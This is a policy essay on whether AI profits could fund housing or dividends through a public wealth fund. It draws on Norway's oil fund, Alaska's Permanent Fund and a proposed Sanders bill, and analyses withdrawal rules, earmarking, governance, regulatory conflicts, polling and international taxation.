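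Spending only the real return keeps the fund's purchasing power steady. If 100 kroner earn 5% in a year when prices rise by 2%, the government can take out 3 kroner, and the remaining 102 buy as much as the original 100 did.

In an ordinary year the Norwegian government aims to withdraw only 2.7% of the fund's value. Its *Fiscal policy in 2026* explains that the government wants room to spend more in a recession, and that after a fall in the fund's value it would cut withdrawals gradually over several years. Both practices raise average withdrawals to about 3% over time.

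The money goes into the ordinary budget, with no share reserved for housing or for direct payments to individuals. The government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The November budget deal added 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). That addition is about 0.03% of the fund.

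Norway has come to depend on withdrawals from the fund, which paid for 24% of public spending in 2025, compared with 3% in 2001. If the fund permanently lost half its value and the government kept withdrawing 2.7% of it each year, the government would have to cut spending or raise taxes by an amount equal to about 12% of its budget. If it kept withdrawing the same amount of money, it would be taking 5.4% a year from a fund that earns 3%. Blöchliger and Jin report a debate in Norway about adding a direct limit on public spending.

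Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, worries most about a slump lasting ten years. Tax revenue would fall and unemployment benefits would rise while the fund was shrinking, so the pressure on politicians to overspend would be greatest when the fund could least afford it. "A lost decade would be the ultimate test of the fund model," Tangen said, quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

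Norway's fund has not made homes cheap. House prices in Norway have risen more over the past two decades than in any other Nordic country, and housing costs take one of the largest shares of household income in the OECD. Blöchliger and Jin attribute much of this to green belts, zoning and the protection of farmland, none of which a government can fix by withdrawing more money from the fund.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

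Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the Permanent Fund, which was worth $86.3 billion in February 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The legislature can spend only the fund's earnings. Under a 2018 law, it takes out 5% of the fund's average value over five years each year, and this money now supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted revenue.

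The 5% limit applies to the total withdrawn, and the legislature decides each year how much of that to pay out as dividends. A formula in an older law would give residents about half of the fund's average earnings. But according to News From The States, the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that lawmakers may ignore the formula because it is not in the constitution.

Lawmakers have ignored it ever since. Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, which cites Alaska as a model, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Dividends fell because lawmakers needed the money for other things, not because the fund had lost two-thirds of its value.

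Governor Mike Dunleavy's budget followed the formula and proposed a 2026 dividend of about $3,650 a person. That would have cost $2.4 billion and left a $1.5 billion deficit, according to the Juneau Independent. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, and negotiators settled on $1,200, including $200 for energy bills.

Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so lawmakers balance the budget partly by shrinking the dividend. In 2026, a family of four received $9,800 less than the formula would have given it, whether it earned $40,000 or $400,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would have taken much more from the richer family.

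The House passed the budget by 21 votes to 19, and the Republican minority wanted bigger cheques, the Miami Herald reports. The majority, a coalition of mostly Democrats and independents, put more of the money into services, a split that outsiders might not expect. A federal fund that paid for both cheques and homes would create the same competition, and homes would not necessarily win.

### Work and poverty in Alaska

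The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had looked like Alaska's before the dividend began in 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They argue that some people worked less because they had more money, but that residents also spent their dividends locally, which created jobs.

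Alaska's dividend is better evidence about a universal payment than any trial with a thousand recipients, because everybody in the state got the money. But the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and the comparison with other states begins during an oil boom that they did not share in the same way. The Alaska evidence does not show that people would keep working as much on $12,000 a year, and recipients of that sum in the OpenResearch trial worked a little less.

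Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year above the poverty line, in a state of about 740,000 people. The effect was large for Alaska Natives in rural areas, where paid work is scarce and prices are high. A $1,000 dividend helps less than the larger ones of earlier years, so the cuts since 2022 have probably reversed some of the reduction in poverty.

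### When a fund loses half its value

The Sanders bill would let Congress spend 5% of its fund's average value over twelve months. The table compares this rule with Alaska's five-year average and with a promise to keep paying $350 billion a year. It assumes that the fund is worth $7 trillion when AI shares lose half their value on the first day of a fiscal year and never recover. It also assumes that the remaining shares earn 5% a year and that the fund can raise enough cash from them to make its payments.

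| Year after the fall | 5% of that year's value | 5% of the five-year average | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175 billion | $315 billion | $350 billion |
| 2 | $175 billion | $279 billion | $350 billion |
| 3 | $175 billion | $241 billion | $350 billion |
| 4 | $175 billion | $203 billion | $350 billion |
| 5 | $175 billion | $164 billion | $350 billion |
| Fund after five years | $3.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

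Under the bill's rule, the fund would survive, but the housing budget would halve immediately. At $364,000 a home, the money would pay for 480,000 homes a year instead of 960,000, and agencies that had signed contracts for two years ahead could not pay all their builders. The five-year average would give agencies time to finish, since the budget would fall by only 10% in the first year, but the fund would end up 11% smaller and pay slightly less from the fifth year on. The fixed payment would protect builders completely until the fund ran out in the fifteenth year.

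Read literally, the bill bases the spending limit on an average over the same fiscal year in which Congress spends the money, so nobody would know the exact limit until the year was over.

A fund that holds many kinds of assets is less likely to halve in value, though it can still lose a lot. Norway's fund owns bonds and shares in thousands of companies, but AI companies make up much of the world's stock market. DW quotes an estimate that a slump in AI shares would cut the fund's value by around 18%, while other press accounts give 35%. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, thinks a breakdown in relations between major countries could cut it by 30–40%. The Sanders fund would own only AI companies, so it would bear the full fall in their share prices.

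Paying out 5% of the fund each year may be too much even without a crash. If AI shares earned the 3% real return that Norway forecasts, the fund would lose about 2% of its purchasing power a year, or a third in twenty years. AI shares could earn much more. Paying out 2.7% of $7 trillion would provide $189 billion, a little over half of what the Sanders plan promises to spend.

### Reserving money for housing

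Earmarking revenue protects a purpose such as housing. A housing agency that knows next year's revenue can plan several years of construction, and it can borrow against the revenue because lenders expect to be repaid. Once the agency has sold bonds on those terms, a later legislature that took the revenue away would be breaking a contract.

A legislature can weaken an earmark by cutting other spending on the same purpose. Suppose a state spends $1 billion a year on housing from its ordinary budget and then earmarks another $500 million from an AI levy. If lawmakers cut the ordinary housing budget to $600 million, total housing spending rises by only $100 million, even though the whole levy went to housing as the law required.

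Economists have tested whether earmarking money for a purpose raises spending on it by studying American state lotteries, many of which reserve their profits for schools. Thomas Garrett found in 2001 that Ohio's lottery had not raised the state's total spending on education. Neva Novarro, who compared many states, estimated in 2005 that each dollar of lottery profit raised education spending by 79 cents where the state earmarked it and 43 cents where it did not. Earmarking therefore seems to work only partly, and its effect seems to vary by state.

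Until 2008, Austria's provinces had to spend certain federal money on housing subsidies. After the government removed that condition, spending on the subsidies fell, though low interest rates also reduced demand for subsidised loans.

Lawmakers can make offsetting harder by requiring the ordinary housing budget to stay at or above its old level. The required amount has to rise with prices. If it stayed at $1 billion while prices rose by 3% a year, after ten years it would buy only as much housing as about $740 million buys at the start.

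Alaska's experience suggests that a promise in an ordinary law lasts only as long as lawmakers want it to. A constitutional promise is much stronger, but also hard to change when it stops making sense. If AI profits rose tenfold and the whole gain had to go to housing, a government could end up paying builders ever more for the same homes while schools lacked money. Reserving a fixed share of the gain for housing, such as a third, would limit this risk.

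### The commission in the Sanders bill

The U.S. Senate bill would put the shares under an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One seat would be for labour and another for national security or public safety. Others would be for people with experience in managing public funds, in AI and in privacy.

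No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and they could not take a job with one for five years after their service ended.

These limits are weaker than they look. If one party controls both the House and the Senate, its leaders write all the lists, and they could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents. The bill does not stagger the terms, so all seven could expire at about the same time, allowing one president to replace the whole commission. Courts may also decline to enforce the protection against removal. The Supreme Court has narrowed such protections since 2020, and in 2025 it let President Trump keep dismissed members of several independent agencies out of office while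 they challenged their dismissals in court.

The commission would cast all of the fund's votes and elect as many directors as its shares allow. Half the shares is nearly always enough to win, because many private shareholders don't vote. If holders of 80% of the private shares voted, the commission would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%.

Its directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could lawfully advance these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use its shares to coordinate rival companies.

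### What the votes are for

Directors normally look after the company and its shareholders, who do not bear most of the harm the company might do to others. Suppose releasing a new model would earn $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, mostly to people who could never collect compensation. Shareholders would gain from the release. The public as a whole would lose, even if it owned half the shares and so received $1 billion of the profit, because the expected damage is $5 billion. Directors with the bill's instructions could vote to delay the release.

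Sanders makes the case in terms of democracy. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) quotes him as saying that the future of AI "must not be decided behind closed doors in Silicon Valley".

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* overstates the problem when it argues that the bill defeats its own purpose because companies that act against their financial interests will not stay profitable enough to support the fund. A company can give up some profit and survive. If the directors' decisions reduced the companies' value by 10%, the payout would fall from about $1,030 a person to $927, which many people might accept for safer AI. But the bill lists five goals without ranking them, so nobody, including a housing agency that depended on the payout, can tell in advance how much profit the commission would give up,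 or for what.

The safety argument also doesn't require public ownership. Congress could give a regulator the power to block a dangerous model and leave the shares in private hands.

### Owning the companies it regulates

Critics expect politicians to use a public fund's shareholder votes for their own ends, such as keeping a data centre open in a marginal district. Research on American public pension funds gives some support to this. Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh found that funds with more state officials on their boards earned less on their private equity investments. Syed and colleagues favour a public fund but want strict rules to keep party politics out of its investment decisions.

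Norway limits the problem by keeping its fund out of Norwegian companies and holding less than 10% of the votes in nearly every listed company it invests in, so Norwegian politicians rarely regulate the companies the fund invests in. The Sanders fund, by contrast, would own half of each large U.S. company in one industry.

Public ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate the companies less strictly. If Congress passed a safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payout would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller cheque but not the accidents the rule prevented, even if the rule were worth far more to the public than the fund's loss. The government already receives 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit through the corporate tax. Owning half the shares as well would raise its claim to about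 60 cents.

The 1998 tobacco settlement gave American states a financial interest in cigarette companies, which make yearly payments to them. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a judgment, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of state governments then asked the court to reduce the bond.

The conflict between owning a company and regulating it is manageable in some places. Norway owns two-thirds of Equinor, the oil company it regulates, and since the 1970s has separated the regulator, the company and the ministry that holds the shares. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries and found that this separation worked best where institutions were already strong.

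Companies might also offer the public shares in exchange for the protection from regulation and competition that Zuckerman warns about. If a company worth $850 billion gave the public 5%, its shareholders would lose $42.5 billion. If the gift stopped a rule or a rival that would have cut the company's value by 10%, they would avoid losing $85 billion.

The term "crony capitalism" fits voluntary deals better than the Sanders bill, although Reason quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the bill "the most hideous form" of it. The bill would treat every company above its sales threshold alike, while a president who negotiates company by company, as Trump has done with Intel and US Steel, can reward friends. Still, the bill would leave the government owning half of the established companies and none of the small ones trying to replace them.

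Congress could reduce these conflicts by taking shares without votes, as the economist James Meade wanted. The public would then get the money but no say over AI, and would still have a financial reason to oppose strict rules.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The survey firm Verasight polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, just as Sanders introduced the bill. Of these, 849 read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock" to "a fund owned by the American public", and 69% supported the proposal. The other 841 read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample. That implies a margin of more than five points for the difference between the two groups, so the lower support when Sanders was named could be chance.

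Press reports presented the 69% as a result for the full sample, though only half of it was asked that question. The wording probably raised support, because it did not mention that existing shareholders, including pension funds, would lose half their holdings, or that a government commission would vote the shares. Respondents could not answer "don't know", and only 21% supported the idea strongly.

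Support was lower in a poll Verasight ran earlier that month, which let just over 1,000 people choose as many AI policies as they liked from a list. A tax on AI to fund a dividend came first, but only 39.9% chose it, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The two polls tested different proposals, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but support for sharing AI wealth looks broad and not very firm.

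In the same June survey, 81% of respondents would let the federal government block the release of a risky AI system, more than supported public shareholding. When asked about the regulations that AI companies propose, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% to protect the public.

### The parties and the industry

Neither party's leaders in Congress had adopted public ownership of AI companies by early December 2026. Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats. Other Democrats prefer to collect money from the industry without taking control of it. In 2025, for example, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, for retraining and infrastructure. Most Republicans in Congress oppose new taxes on business, but Trump has spoken favorably of a public stake, and Senator Josh Hawley has worked with Democrats on AI and jobs.

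The industry has spent its political money mainly on influencing regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards. The Sanders bill would cost the companies' owners about $7 trillion, so they would have reason to spend far more to stop it.

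### Countries that use AI but own none of it

The Sanders fund would pay only Americans, although AI companies sell to the whole world. Other countries would still benefit from cheaper services, but most of the profit would go to American shareholders and the American government. Other countries could not all copy the bill, because it would take half of each company, and only two governments could take half of the same company.

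Syed and colleagues propose a formula for dividing the right to tax AI between countries. Each country's share would depend on how much its people use the AI, how much revenue and how many users the country provides, and what physical operations take place there. Suppose these four factors count equally and a company has $10 billion of taxable income. A country with 4% of the use, revenue and users but no data centres or robots could tax 3% of that income, or $300 million. At a rate of 25%, it would collect $75 million, even if the company reported all its profits elsewhere.

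More than 130 countries negotiated a plan through the OECD that would let them tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above 10% of revenue, shared out according to where customers are. If an AI company had €100 billion in sales and €30 billion in profit, countries would share the right to tax €5 billion of that profit. A country with 2% of the sales could tax €100 million and would collect €25 million at a 25% rate. The treaty never took effect, and the United States withdrew its support in January 2025.

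Both formulas assign taxing rights by where the customer is, which leaves out some of the countries that could lose most. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines. If an American bank replaced its Manila call centre with an American AI system, the sale, the users and the servers could all be in the United States. The Philippines would lose the wages and the taxes on them and gain no taxing rights in return.

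Money from an agreement to share extreme profits could reach such countries. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits that reached a large share of the world's output. A company might sign because such profits seem unlikely, and the money could go wherever it was most needed. But the promise would be hard to enforce, because a company that rich would have strong reasons to contest it and the means to do so.

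A country can also get a share of the gains by buying stock in AI companies. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia and holds stakes in most of the other large technology companies. Buying 1% of $14 trillion worth of AI companies would cost $140 billion, or $2,800 a person in a country of 50 million. Norway could pay for its shares with oil revenue. A poor country would have to borrow at high interest rates, and if AI shares then fell, it would still owe the debt but lack the dividends meant to pay for homes.
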